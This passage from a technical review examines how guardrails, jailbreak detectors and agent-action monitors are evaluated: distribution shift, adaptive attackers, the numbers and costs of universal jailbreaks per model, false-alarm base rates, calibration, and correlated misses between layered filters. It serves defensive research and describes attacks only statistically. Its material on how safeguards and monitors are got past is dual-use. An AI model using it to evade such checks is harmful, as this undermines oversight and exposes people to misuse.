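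They also trained 100 copies of each probe from different random starting points and kept the one that did best on separate validation data. This reduced the weighted test error by a median of 0.003, which was much less than the improvement from changing the probe's design. The linear probe had an error of 0.064, and the best design had an error of 0.025.

Kramár and colleagues carefully built shifts into their tests. For example, the ordinary traffic came from one Google product in the training data and another in the test data, and they set the thresholds without using any long inputs. But they knew that long inputs were a problem, designed probes to handle them, and used test results to help choose among the designs. The study is good evidence that developers can fix a shift once they have identified it. It is weaker evidence about shifts that nobody has noticed yet, or even about other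 long inputs, since all the long prompts were made of code.

The selected probe still missed 26.25% of attacks spread over several turns, although its training data included such conversations. It missed 42.46% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a general-purpose judge, also missed more of the long attacks (55.41%) than the short ones (11.37%).

### Holding out a topic or a dataset

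Researchers can't test on future data, so they imitate it by withholding part of the data they have. In a *held-out-topic test*, they remove all examples of one type of harm or attack from the training data and test on that type. In a *held-out-dataset test*, they remove everything from one source and test on that source. Both are stricter than the usual method of splitting each dataset at random, which leaves very similar items in the training and test sets.

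Fomin shows how much the usual method of splitting data at random can overstate a detector's performance. Fomin trained linear probes on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, using 18 datasets with about 105,000 items, and measured them by AUC, the probability that a random malicious item gets a higher score than a random harmless one. The AUC was 0.996 with random splits, but fell to 0.912 when Fomin held out each dataset in turn. Three other models had gaps of 8 to 16.5 points. *False Sense of Security* (2025) also found that probes with over 98% accuracy on familiar data lost between 15 and 99 points on unfamiliar data.

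Scores probably fall because probes partly learn which dataset an item comes from. Six of Fomin's datasets are entirely malicious and five entirely harmless, so a probe that recognises the layout of an office email or a certain password game can infer the label from that alone. A separate classifier identified the correct dataset for 96.6% of items. When Fomin tried to remove this information by deleting the directions in the activations that best identified the dataset, accuracy on held-out datasets dropped by another 1.75 points, apparently because some of those directions also carry information about harm. Six other standard remedies changed accuracy by at most one point.

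Some of the gap may come from the way Fomin calculated it. The 0.912 combines scores from 17 separately trained probes (Fomin merged two of the datasets), and the same score may not mean the same thing for each probe. But individual datasets also show large drops. On one mixed collection of jailbreaks and harmless prompts, accuracy was 94.5% when the training data included other items from that collection and 69.1% when it didn't.

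Fomin also held out whole categories, which allows a direct comparison of accuracy:

| Material tested | One dataset held out | Whole category held out |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Indirect prompt injection | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Harmless prompts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

The difference is large for plain harmful requests because the two datasets in that category, AdvBench and HarmBench, resemble each other. Training a probe on one partly prepares it for the other. The jailbreak and injection datasets have less in common with others in their categories, and removing those others from the training data as well makes little difference. The result of a held-out test therefore depends heavily on whether similar data remains in the training set.

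This also affects the more encouraging results of Islam and Surdeanu, who trained a small guardrail on WildGuardMix with and without four topics. Removing the topics barely changed its F1 scores on three of them: disinformation stayed at 98.9, fraud went from 89.9 to 88.9, and violence went from 98.7 to 100. The score on copyright fell from 87.3 to 62.2. They conclude that the guardrail learned general signs of harm instead of memorising topics. But the training data still included a second WildGuardMix category about misinformation, as well as topics closely related to fraud and violence. It had no topic closely related to copyright, so the copyright result may be the best of the four for predicting how a guardrail will handle an entirely new kind of harm.

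Even the F1 of 62.2 makes the result look better than it is. WildGuardMix assigns these topics only to unsafe prompts, so if each topic's test contained only those prompts, there could be no false positives, and an F1 of 62.2 would mean a detection rate of about 45%.

The same guardrail, also trained on WildGuardMix, had an average F1 of 86.9 on WildGuardMix itself, 82.1 on AEGIS 2.0 and 55.3 on ToxicChat. The AEGIS 2.0 score benefits from the overlap in prompts. The ToxicChat score probably involves all three kinds of shift. ToxicChat contains different conversations, its annotators were more lenient about doubtful prompts, and F1 depends on the share of harmful items. A poorly placed threshold can also lower the score. Even when Islam and Surdeanu trained a version on ToxicChat, choosing a better threshold raised its F1 from 67 to 75.

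A held-out topic therefore imitates a new harm among familiar users, in a familiar format and under an unchanged policy. A held-out dataset imitates a move to a different application, but it changes so much at once that you can't tell from a bad score what went wrong. Researchers can limit this problem by choosing datasets that each represent one kind of change, as in *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of prompt-injection detectors. For example, one of its datasets has instructions hidden in documents, and another contains harmless prompts with words that are typical of attacks. Researchers still regularly use held-out datasets. In *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) trained a separate version of their guardrail on each of three datasets so that they could test on held-out ones.

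Adding more items doesn't make these tests much more representative. Fomin's 105,000 items provide only 17 examples of a change of dataset, all from existing sources. The results also vary widely, so an average over 17 of them is a weak basis for predicting the result on a new dataset. On one held-out dataset, probes caught 98.9% of the attacks when they used activations from Llama-3.1-8B and none when they used activations from Qwen-3.5-2B.

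Splitting the data by date comes closer to what an operator faces, because the detector is tested on prompts that appeared after its training data. Piet and colleagues used such a split to test weekly retraining. They retrained their detector every week on new prompts, using its own verdicts as labels, and reduced its miss rate from 4% to 0.3% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. This works only while jailbreaks change gradually, since a detector that doesn't recognise a completely new attack will label it harmless and then train on that wrong label. Their 2023 data is also partly reconstructed, because they sampled jailbreaks from a website in proportion to users' votes. And they assume that attackers either don't know about the detector or don't adapt their prompts to get past it.

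## Testing against people who adapt their attacks

Most guardrail tests use a list of attacks written in advance, so the score measures resistance to that list. An *adaptive attacker* changes the attack in response to the defence, and needs to find only one that the filter misses, however many known attacks it stops.

Adaptive attackers can do much better than tests using fixed lists of attacks suggest. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that such attackers fully or substantially broke 12 well-known defences. This doesn't make earlier results wrong. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) retested published defences against an attacker who knew how they worked, and presents its findings as the results of a harder test rather than a correction of the earlier ones.

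A defence with a low average miss rate can still be easy to exploit. Suppose a test has 100 kinds of attack with ten harmful requests in each, and the model answers anything that gets past the filter. Filter A stops 99 kinds completely but always misses the other one, so its miss rate is 1%. Filter B misses a random 5% of attempts, whatever the kind. An attacker who tries one kind after another needs about 50 attempts to get a first answer past A, and about 20 to get one past B. But once the attacker finds the kind A misses, they can reuse it every time, so getting 20 answers takes about 70 attempts against A and 400 against B.

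A *universal jailbreak* is an attack that works across a wide range of harmful requests. The average miss rate doesn't show whether one exists, because it counts repeatable failures the same as ones that happened by chance.

### Success rates, attempts, hours and money

Evaluators use four main units to describe how well a system resists attack. They must hold different conditions constant for each unit and use the same definition of success for all four.

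| Unit | What else must be the same in both tests | What the number leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Requests, attack methods, tries allowed per request | How many tries each success took |
| Number of attempts | Attackers' skill, feedback after a failure, what counts as one attempt | Time spent preparing each attempt |
| Expert hours | Skill, tools, prior knowledge, level of access | How long a novice would need |
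| Money | Prices, tools, skill, accounting method | Often unpaid time and the cost of building tools |

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with success rates. If an attack succeeds on the first try against one model and only on the tenth against another, its success rate is 100% against both in a test that allows ten tries. The paper proposes measuring the computation an attack uses, much as cryptographers measure the work needed to break a code. One automated attack succeeded within ten tries on 99% of requests to the smallest Qwen2.5 model tested and 97% of requests to the largest, but reaching a 50% success rate took 2.5 times as much computation against the largest. However, this measure includes the target model's own computation, so a larger model can look harder to break even if the attack succeeds after the same number of tries.

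Gray Swan runs public contests to break AI models and also sells guardrails. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that in the November 2026 contest, the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If attempts were independent, 100 of them would have a 26% chance of succeeding at least once against GPT-6.1 Terra, and would almost certainly succeed at least once against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Real attempts aren't independent, because people learn from failures, and an average over all contestants doesn't measure how well the best of them could do.

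The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, measures how long experts need to jailbreak a system. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the first. The second took more than 7 hours and required a new attack. Both tests concerned biological misuse, and both ended with a universal jailbreak. The institute had also found universal jailbreaks in every other system it had tested by then.

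The fortyfold increase is good evidence that the second system was better defended, because a known attack no longer sufficed. The exact ratio is much less certain, since it compares only two searches, and another expert might have had the right idea after two hours. In a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the institute called attack time a "pretty rough metric". He gives 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, so one figure per model would hide most of the variation between subjects.

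Attack costs in dollars are hard to compare across evaluations because they depend on what each evaluator counts. Gray Swan (2025) reports 62,000 successful attacks in a contest that paid $171,800 in prizes, or $2.77 per success. A skilled attacker would charge more than that, but most of the work in the contest was unpaid. Each success was also a single break, which may not work on other requests.

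### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation in Berkeley, California, tested four leading models with the same set of attacks in the summer of 2026. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, report these results:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 attacks designed by an expert | Average cost of finding one by random search |
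|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated at over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated at over $14,000 |

The researchers built the attacks by combining 67 components, mostly adapted from public sources. They wrote 72 harmful requests in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. An attack had to succeed on at least half of 8 requests in an area, then on at least half of 24 others, before the researchers ran it on all 72. They counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on at least 54 of the 72 requests (75%) in at least one area.

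The test conditions were nearly identical, though Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ran at a lower reasoning setting in the first round. Timm and colleagues say more reasoning generally makes models harder to break, so the lower setting shouldn't have helped the two models that resisted the attacks. The tests went through each company's own interface, so the results apply to the model and its surrounding safeguards together.

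Skill made a large difference. About 6% of the random attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal, compared with 77% of the expert's. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were about 2% and 46%. All the expert attacks came from one person, who relied on general experience and didn't tailor them to any of the models, so these figures show the effect of skill without adaptation.

An automated judge decides whether an attack succeeded by checking whether the answer complies, addresses the request and contains enough of the harmful information. Compared with human labels on 600 answers, the judge counted 2.3% of harmless outcomes as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. At that miss rate, it would record about 55 successes for an attack that worked on all 72 requests, barely enough to count as universal.

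In biology the judge missed a third of real successes, so even a perfect attack would register on only about 48. That may help explain why the random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models. This can't be the only reason, because the expert's attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks on the older Grok 4.3. The miss rates are rough estimates, partly because the researchers chose much of the labelled sample to balance the judge's positive and negative verdicts.

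The cost of breaking a model also depends on how it is calculated. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch announcement, gives a cost of $24 for Grok 4.5 in the cyber area, which is FAR.AI's spending divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The technical report also estimates that an attacker would pay $206 to find and confirm just one universal jailbreak with a cheap first screening, and $954 without it.

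According to the announcement, the cost of breaking the four models varied by more than a hundredfold, but that ratio compares costs from different calculations. If both costs assume an attacker who screens first, the median for Grok 4.5 across the five areas is $164, and the gap is at least 87-fold. Without screening, the median is $925 and the gap is at least 15-fold. The models rank in the same order in all these calculations, so the ranking is much more reliable than the dollar figures.

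### Why "held" means only that this effort failed

If none of 1,000 random attacks is a universal jailbreak, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. FAR.AI's components can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways, so the search could have missed at least 300,000 working attacks. That figure is based on the upper limit of the rate and is not an estimate of how many exist.

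The $14,000 figure comes from the same reasoning. FAR.AI's cost formula is roughly

$$\text{cost} \approx c \times m \times \frac{N}{W} \times r$$

where $c$ is the price of one attempt, $m$ the average number of attempts spent on each candidate attack, $N$ the number of candidates, $W$ the number expected to pass, and $r$ a correction for near-duplicates. If no candidate works, $W$ is zero and the cost becomes infinite. FAR.AI then sets $W$ to 3, the most that finding none would allow at 95% confidence. Testing twice as many candidates without success would therefore double the figure, even though the models were no safer. Grok 4.5 gets the same lower bound in biology as Claude Fable 5, because the search found nothing there either.

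Timm and colleagues interpret the bound as the least an attacker would have to spend, but it is a lower bound only on the average cost of this kind of search. An attacker who gets lucky or uses another method could spend less.

FAR.AI also excluded adaptive attacks, because running a separate search against each model for every request would have cost too much. Its researchers note that adaptive methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress, so the omission matters most for the two models that withstood the fixed attacks. FAR.AI says the result isn't a certificate of safety, and its accompanying Minimal Standard covers only fixed attacks. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) uses the phrase "bounded rather than absolute robustness", which fits these results well.

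Gray Swan has since tested some newer models from OpenAI and Google. In its tests of biological misuse, the chance of a break in one attempt was 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. FAR.AI had earlier found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two results don't show that OpenAI's safeguards got worse, because the models and attacks differ and a single break is much easier to achieve than an attack that works on 54 of 72 requests.

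The UK institute counts a jailbreak as universal only if it extracts answers about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards, whereas FAR.AI doesn't check accuracy. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, wants to grade jailbreaks by the capability they provide, their scope and how easy they are to deploy. Replacing a yes-or-no definition with these grades would help readers distinguish a minor break from a serious one, but teams would still need to agree on the attackers' skill and budget.

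### What a guardrail costs its users

A guardrail can also make attacks harder by blocking far too much. All 360 of FAR.AI's requests are harmful, so a model that refused every message would tie for first place. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) index, launched in December, avoids this problem by measuring both whether models answer harmless requests and whether they refuse harmful ones, including under common adversarial techniques. However, it tests only models, not separate guardrails.

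In their 2025 review, Wang and colleagues proposed comparing guardrails on security, efficiency and utility. Security covers the share of attacks that get past the guardrail and the share that also produce a harmful answer. Efficiency covers the extra delay and memory use, calculated by running the model with and without the guardrail. Utility is the false-positive rate. They keep the three separate so a buyer can see whether a more secure guardrail is also slower or blocks ordinary users more often.

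The delay figure depends on the mix of attacks and harmless requests in the test. An input filter that blocks a request saves the time the model would have spent answering it. In a test made up mostly of attacks, a filter could therefore appear to speed up the service even if it slows it down for nearly all real users. Evaluators can avoid this by timing harmless requests separately.

Like other success rates, the security figures depend on how long the attacker keeps trying. Wang and colleagues include attacks that respond to feedback from the guardrail. *SelfGrader* (2026) follows their set-up and reports that Prompt Guard let through 93% of the prompts from one adaptive attack. That figure counts prompts that passed the filter, not harmful answers, and it comes from a paper that promotes a competing detector. Adding attempts or hours to the three-way comparison would also show how much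 work the attacker had to do.

### Fixed tests and changing ones

A major advantage of fixed tests is that anyone with the prompts can repeat them. A developer can run the same attacks before and after an update and see what changed. MLCommons, for example, has designed a jailbreak benchmark that scores a system on plain requests, then again under attack. The difference between the scores shows how much the attacks weaken the system. MLCommons also keeps the results away from the model and the stock of prompts to avoid contaminating later tests.

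A fixed list of attacks becomes less useful as the attacks become known. Timm and colleagues adapted public attacks instead of copying them because they expected companies to have blocked the originals. A rising score on an old list may therefore mean only that developers have blocked the attacks on it.

Tests in which attackers adapt are closer to what an operator faces but much harder to repeat. Experts improve with practice, so seven hours of work in 2026 may achieve more than seven hours did in 2025. The company may also update its safeguards during the test. Researchers also can't publish a working attack in full without helping people misuse the system. FAR.AI removed such details from its public report and offers the complete version only to governments, developers and established security researchers.

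Contests are a partial solution. NIST, the US standards institute, recommends them for measuring how well defences would hold up against real adversaries. Gray Swan hides the models' names from contestants, then reuses attacks from its contests in later tests and keeps the test items private. These tests are fixed but draw on recent, adaptive attacks. However, those attacks worked on the models in the contest, so they may be less suited to finding a new model's weaknesses.

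Evaluators should report results from both fixed tests and tests in which attackers adapt, because the two fail in different ways. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* lists fixed datasets, expert attacks and automated attacks as evidence, and recommends regular reassessment. If a system fails on well-known public attacks, nobody needs to spend hours looking for a new one. If its score on a fixed list improves but experts still break it just as quickly, the developer has probably fixed those attacks without making the system much harder to break.

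To measure what a guardrail adds, an evaluator could randomly assign attackers of similar skill to the same model with or without it. Both groups would get the same time, feedback and definition of success. The evaluator would then report the share of each group that had succeeded by each hour, counting attackers who never succeeded in the group's total. If half the attackers break the unprotected model within two hours and half break the protected one within two and a half, the guardrail has delayed the typical attacker by only half an hour, even if it stops 99% of the attacks on a public list.

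## Counting errors when harm is rare

Attackers are a small minority of a chatbot's users, so most of the messages a guardrail checks are harmless. Even a very low false-positive rate can produce far more false alarms than correct flags.

Let $p$ be the prevalence, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-positive rate. A share $pd$ of all messages is harmful and flagged, and a share $(1-p)f$ is harmless and flagged. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is therefore

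$$\text{precision} = \frac{pd}{pd + (1-p)f}$$

Suppose a filter detects 95% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 0.3% of harmless ones, which is about as good as the leading filters on plain requests in BELLS-O. If one message in 10,000 is harmful, ten million messages include 1,000 harmful ones, and the filter flags 950 of them. It also flags about 30,000 of the 9,999,000 harmless ones, so only about 3% of its flags are correct. On a test set that is half harmful, 99.7% of the same filter's flags would be correct.

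One in 10,000 is realistic for some kinds of content. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.05% show signs of suicidal thoughts. Both figures measure distress rather than misuse, and OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change such estimates a lot. At a base rate of 0.05%, the example filter's precision would be about 14%.

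Studies of agent monitors tend to assume that harm is much more common than one case in 10,000. The best monitor in *StepShield*, a language-model judge, caught 95.4% of the bad runs and flagged 5.6% of the clean ones. If 8.1% of runs go wrong, as the study assumes, 60% of its alerts are correct. If one run in 10,000 went wrong, fewer than 0.2% would be. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests monitors that try to predict misconduct, uses a prevalence of 8% and calls a monitor informative if it misses at most 25% of bad cases and at least 70% of its flags are correct. A monitor that just meets both conditions flags about 2.8% of harmless cases. If only one case in 10,000 were bad, it could flag only about one harmless case in 31,000 for 70% of its flags to be correct.

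Low precision matters less if a flag only triggers another check. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's newer classifiers, which start with an activation probe that takes little compute. In a month of live traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a second classifier, and the whole system marked only 0.05% of requests for refusal. The precision can't be calculated from that rate alone, but if one request in 10,000 was harmful, at most a fifth of those flags could have been correct.

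### What 300 harmless prompts can show

Qwen3Guard-8B flagged none of the 300 plain harmless prompts in BELLS-O. If a filter's true false-positive rate is $f$, the chance that it flags none of $n$ independent harmless prompts is $(1-f)^n$. This chance falls to 5% when

$$f \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the statistical rule of three, a guardrail that raises no false alarms on 300 harmless prompts could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a service with ten million harmless messages would get 100,000 false alarms. Waibl and colleagues calculate the interval by a slightly different method and report 0% to 1.3%.

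To support a claim that the false-alarm rate is below 0.01%, an evaluator needs about 30,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms. One false alarm raises the requirement to about 47,000. Even a filter with a true rate of 0.005%, half the limit, would fail the 30,000-prompt test about 78% of the time by raising at least one false alarm. If the prompts come from ordinary traffic, evaluators can count false alarms by checking only the flagged messages, but counting misses in the same traffic is much harder.

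Small samples also make some rankings meaningless. In BELLS-O, Qwen3Guard-8B has a false-positive rate of 0.0% and gpt-oss-120b has 0.3%, a difference of one prompt. The confidence interval for gpt-oss-120b runs from 0.1% to 1.9%. If one prompt in 10,000 is harmful, its precision could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 9%.

A large number of prompts is less informative if they are variations on a few originals. BET, a jailbreak dataset in BELLS-O, has more than 8,000 harmful prompts, all built from only ten requests. Waibl and colleagues estimate that this makes the variance of a measured error rate about 53 times as large as it would be for unrelated prompts, so the harmful prompts are as informative as roughly 155 independent prompts. BET's harmless prompts all contain the same sentence.

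The rule of three also assumes that future messages resemble the sample. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested a text-similarity guardrail on replies from AI agents, using a threshold chosen to give no false alarms on 192 harmless replies from each of two models. By the rule of three, the true false-alarm rates should have been below about 1.6%. On 192 new harmless replies from each model, with different request templates and source formats, the guardrail flagged 7.8% for one model and 35.9% for the other. Raising the threshold to this level had also cut detections for the first model from 11 of 19 to one. A confidence interval accounts only for chance in sampling, so it can't cover a change in the type of replies.

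Repeating a test doesn't make the sample larger. Waibl and colleagues ran most of their content-moderation tests five times and found that accuracy barely changed between runs. This matters because an unstable judge could rank first by luck, but rerunning the same 300 prompts doesn't provide evidence about other prompts.

Waibl and colleagues compare systems using a *paired test*, which counts only the prompts on which two systems disagree. Qwen3Guard-8B caught 29 harmful requests that IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B missed, and Granite caught nine that Qwen3Guard missed. Two equally good systems would produce a split this uneven only about 0.2% of the time. The confidence intervals for their detection rates overlap, so comparing only the intervals might have missed the difference. The split between Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-120b was 40 to 23. That would happen by chance about 4% of the time,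 which is too often to count as a clear difference when the researchers compared ten pairs of systems.

### F1 and the share of harmful items

F1 depends on precision, so it also changes with prevalence. In terms of the same three rates,

$$F_1 = \frac{2pd}{p + pd + (1-p)f}$$

Here are the results for two filters that both catch 95% of harmful items:

| Share of items that are harmful | Precision at a 0.3% false-positive rate | F1 at 0.3% | Precision at a 0.01% false-positive rate | F1 at 0.01% |
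|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.7% | 97.3% | over 99.9% | 97.4% |
| 1% | 76.2% | 84.6% | 99.0% | 96.9% |
| 0.1% | 24.1% | 38.4% | 90.5% | 92.7% |
| 0.01% | 3.1% | 5.9% | 48.7% | 64.4% |

One filter might raise thirty times as many false alarms as another on real traffic, even though their F1 scores on a balanced test set differ by only 0.1 points and a reader would reasonably treat them as equal.

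If every item in a test is harmful, false alarms are impossible and precision is always 100%. F1 is then just another way to write the detection rate:

$$F_1 = \frac{2d}{1+d}, \qquad d = \frac{F_1}{2-F_1}$$

This applies to two of the seven English prompt benchmarks in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, because all their prompts are harmful. SimpleSafetyTests has 100 prompts, and each published score converts to a whole number of detections, as expected. For example, Qwen3Guard-8B's score of 97.4 in loose mode means it caught 95 of the 100. The shortcut doesn't work for ToxicChat, OpenAI Moderation, Aegis or WildGuardTest, which also contain harmless prompts, or for HarmBench's set of model responses, some of which are harmless.

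A filter that flagged everything would score 100 on the two benchmarks that contain only harmful examples. Most of the guardrails in that report score above 97 on them, which raises their averages. Without these two benchmarks, Qwen3Guard-8B's published average falls from 90.0 to 86.1 and PolyGuard's from 87.0 to 82.1.

Some evaluators use a *weighted F1* instead. They calculate F1 separately for harmful and harmless items, then average the two, weighted by the number of items in each class. Kumar and colleagues chose this as their main metric because harmless requests are more common in practice. But if 1% of items are harmful, the F1 for harmful items makes up only 1% of the average, and a filter that never flags anything has a weighted F1 of 98.5%.

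### Choosing a threshold

It is fairer to compare how much harm filters detect at the same false-positive rate. Evaluators need a score for each item to do this, but guardrails built on language models usually give only a word such as "unsafe", which, as *TWGuard* explains, amounts to a fixed threshold. Researchers who can run the model themselves can often use the probability it assigned to that word as a score.

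In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) used this method on a safety classifier they had trained from Llama-3-8B. When the classifier reasoned before answering, it caught 76.9% of harmful items on average across nine test sets but flagged 15.3% of harmless ones. When they raised the threshold until it flagged no more than 1% of harmless items, it caught only 13.8% of harmful ones. Without reasoning, the classifier was less accurate overall but caught 40.0% at the same 1% limit. An operator who chose by accuracy would have picked the worse option for a service that can tolerate few false alarms.

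Reasoning hurt because it pushed the scores towards 0 or 1. In one example, the model's estimated probability that a harmless message was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as it reasoned. Many wrong verdicts then had the same near-certain scores as correct ones, so no threshold could separate them. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found the same problem in another guardrail, where 99.8% of scores were 0 or 1.

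The quality of the scores is a question of *calibration*. A filter is well calibrated if, for example, 90% of the items it scores at 0.9 are harmful. A common measure, the expected calibration error, sorts items into groups by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\right|$$

where $n_b$ of the $N$ items fall in group $b$. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that guardrails of the time were usually overconfident, and that even WildGuard, one of the better ones, had an average error above 10%. Good classification doesn't guarantee good calibration. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the strongest classifiers but had less reliable confidence than the model the paper introduces.

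Calibration also depends on prevalence. Suppose a filter is perfectly calibrated on a balanced test set. A harmful message is then nine times as likely as a harmless one to score 0.9. If only one message in 10,000 is harmful and nothing else changes, about one in 1,100 messages with that score is harmful, even though the score still implies a 90% chance.

Evaluators can avoid interpreting the scores as probabilities by raising the threshold until the filter flags no more than a chosen share of harmless examples, say 5%. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested how well this works for jailbreak detectors that read a model's internal signals. They set thresholds on 200 curated instructions, then applied them to real users' harmless prompts from ToxicChat. One detector, MTK, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of those prompts, depending on the model it was reading.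 The sample was also small for stricter limits, since a 1% limit allows only two of the 200 instructions to score above the threshold.

A system can also refuse a smaller share of live requests than of test requests. Cunningham and colleagues set two earlier versions of Anthropic's system to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, and these refused only 0.073% and 0.038% of live requests. However, some groups of users can get many false alarms even when the average is low. For the first-generation system, an appendix to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives a false-positive rate of 1.5% on one set of chemistry questions and 26% on a harder set, so a chemist might reasonably find that system unusable.

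A rule for when to refer cases to a person can also fail when the data changes. *UniGuard* (2026) set a confidence threshold at which a guardrail was expected to decide about 80% of cases automatically and refer the rest. On three new benchmarks, a version without the paper's calibration training decided only 34% to 42% automatically. Its F1 on those cases was high only because it had referred most of the difficult ones.

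Researchers often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting AUC (also called AUROC), which averages over all thresholds, including ones that no operator would use. Tehabsim and colleagues found that some detectors with a high AUC caught few prompts from certain jailbreak families at a low false-positive rate. They recommend reporting the detection rate for each family at a stated false-positive rate, checked on realistic traffic, with AUC only as a supplement.

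BELLS-O tests each system at its default setting, so it can't show which would be best at the same false-positive rate. It includes both modes of Qwen3Guard-8B. Switching from strict to loose mode lowers detection on plain requests from 94.9% to 82.3%, but strict mode already raised no false alarms on the 300 harmless prompts. A test with so few harmless prompts, all of them clear-cut, can't show what an operator would gain from loose mode.

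### One score or several

Even with perfect measurements, two operators can have good reasons to choose different filters. If a miss costs $C_m$ and a false alarm costs $C_f$, the average cost of errors per item is

$$p(1-d)\,C_m + (1-p)f\,C_f$$

The two best prompt-injection detectors in BELLS-O are Lakera Guard, which catches 95.6% of injections and flags 14.4% of harmless prompts, and PIGuard, which catches 92.1% and flags 0.3%. Suppose a company has an agent that pays invoices, and 1% of the documents it reads contain an injection. If a miss costs $10,000 on average and a false alarm costs $5 of an employee's time, errors cost about $5,100 per 1,000 documents with Lakera Guard and $7,900 with PIGuard.

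Now suppose a travel site uses an assistant to summarise web pages. One page in 10,000 contains an injection, a miss costs $100, and a false alarm costs $1 in lost business. For every million pages, errors would cost the site about $144,000 with Lakera Guard and $3,800 with PIGuard. The first company should choose Lakera Guard, but the travel site should choose PIGuard.

The choice for the first company is less certain than the arithmetic makes it look, because the two products' detection rates could differ by anywhere from 0.9 to 6.1 points. Even at 0.9 points, Lakera Guard would be slightly cheaper for that company.

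The equal-weight average of the detection rate and the share of harmless prompts let through is 95.9 for PIGuard and 90.6 for Lakera Guard, so the first company would choose wrongly if it relied on that score. At a prevalence of one in 10,000, weighting the two rates equally also means counting one miss as being as bad as 9,999 false alarms. The BELLS score that Mariaccia and colleagues used rests on the same assumption.

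Speed and price can matter as much as errors. On the BELLS-O jailbreaks, GPT-5-nano's detection rate was only 1.4 percentage points lower than GPT-5.2's. Screening ten million prompts would cost about $620 with GPT-5-nano and $10,500 with GPT-5.2, but GPT-5-nano was slower, taking 1.81 seconds per prompt compared with 1.25 for GPT-5.2. A company that reviews old conversations overnight would probably choose GPT-5-nano, while one that makes users wait for the result might pay for GPT-5.2.

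There is still a case for a single score. A buyer has to choose one product, and that choice implicitly gives each metric a weight. Separate metrics also make it easy for a vendor to advertise only the one on which its product leads, which is harder if an evaluator fixes the formula before seeing the results. Mariaccia and colleagues wanted one measure because they see misuse detection as one general ability.

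The best compromise is probably to publish the separate rates with their counts, then estimate how much harm the errors would do in a few described applications. Readers who weigh the errors differently or expect a different prevalence can then redo the calculation, which they couldn't do from a composite score alone.

### Filters that miss the same things

Operators often add a second filter to catch what the first one misses. If two filters each miss 5% of harmful items and their errors are independent, both miss only 0.25%. If they miss exactly the same items, both miss 5%, and the second filter adds nothing. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* gives the general formula for two filters that read the same input:

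$$P(\text{both miss}) = m_1m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two filters' miss rates and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses. If both miss rates are 5% and the correlation is 0.43, 2.3% of harmful items get past both filters, about nine times the 0.25% expected if the misses were independent.

The figure of 0.43 comes from *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), which tested whether checks on AI agents' actions fail independently. The test had 560 actions that should have been blocked, such as deleting a production database. Two language-model judges each missed 10.5% of them. If their errors had been independent, 1.1% of the actions would have got past both judges, but 5.2% did. A set of 174 text-matching rules missed more on its own (13.4%), but only 1.3% of the actions got past both the rules and one of the judges, close to the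 1.4% expected from independent errors.

A filter's own accuracy is therefore a poor guide to what it adds. Yang found that extra rules for cloud services cut the rule set's miss rate by a fifth, but they caught nothing that groups of three judges had missed. The paired results in BELLS-O show the same thing for ordinary moderation. Qwen3Guard-8B missed 56 of the 1,100 plain harmful requests, and the published counts reveal how many of those another filter caught:

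| Second filter | Its own detection rate | Caught of Qwen3Guard-8B's 56 misses |
|---|---|---|
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 93.1% | 9 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 92.9% | 12 |
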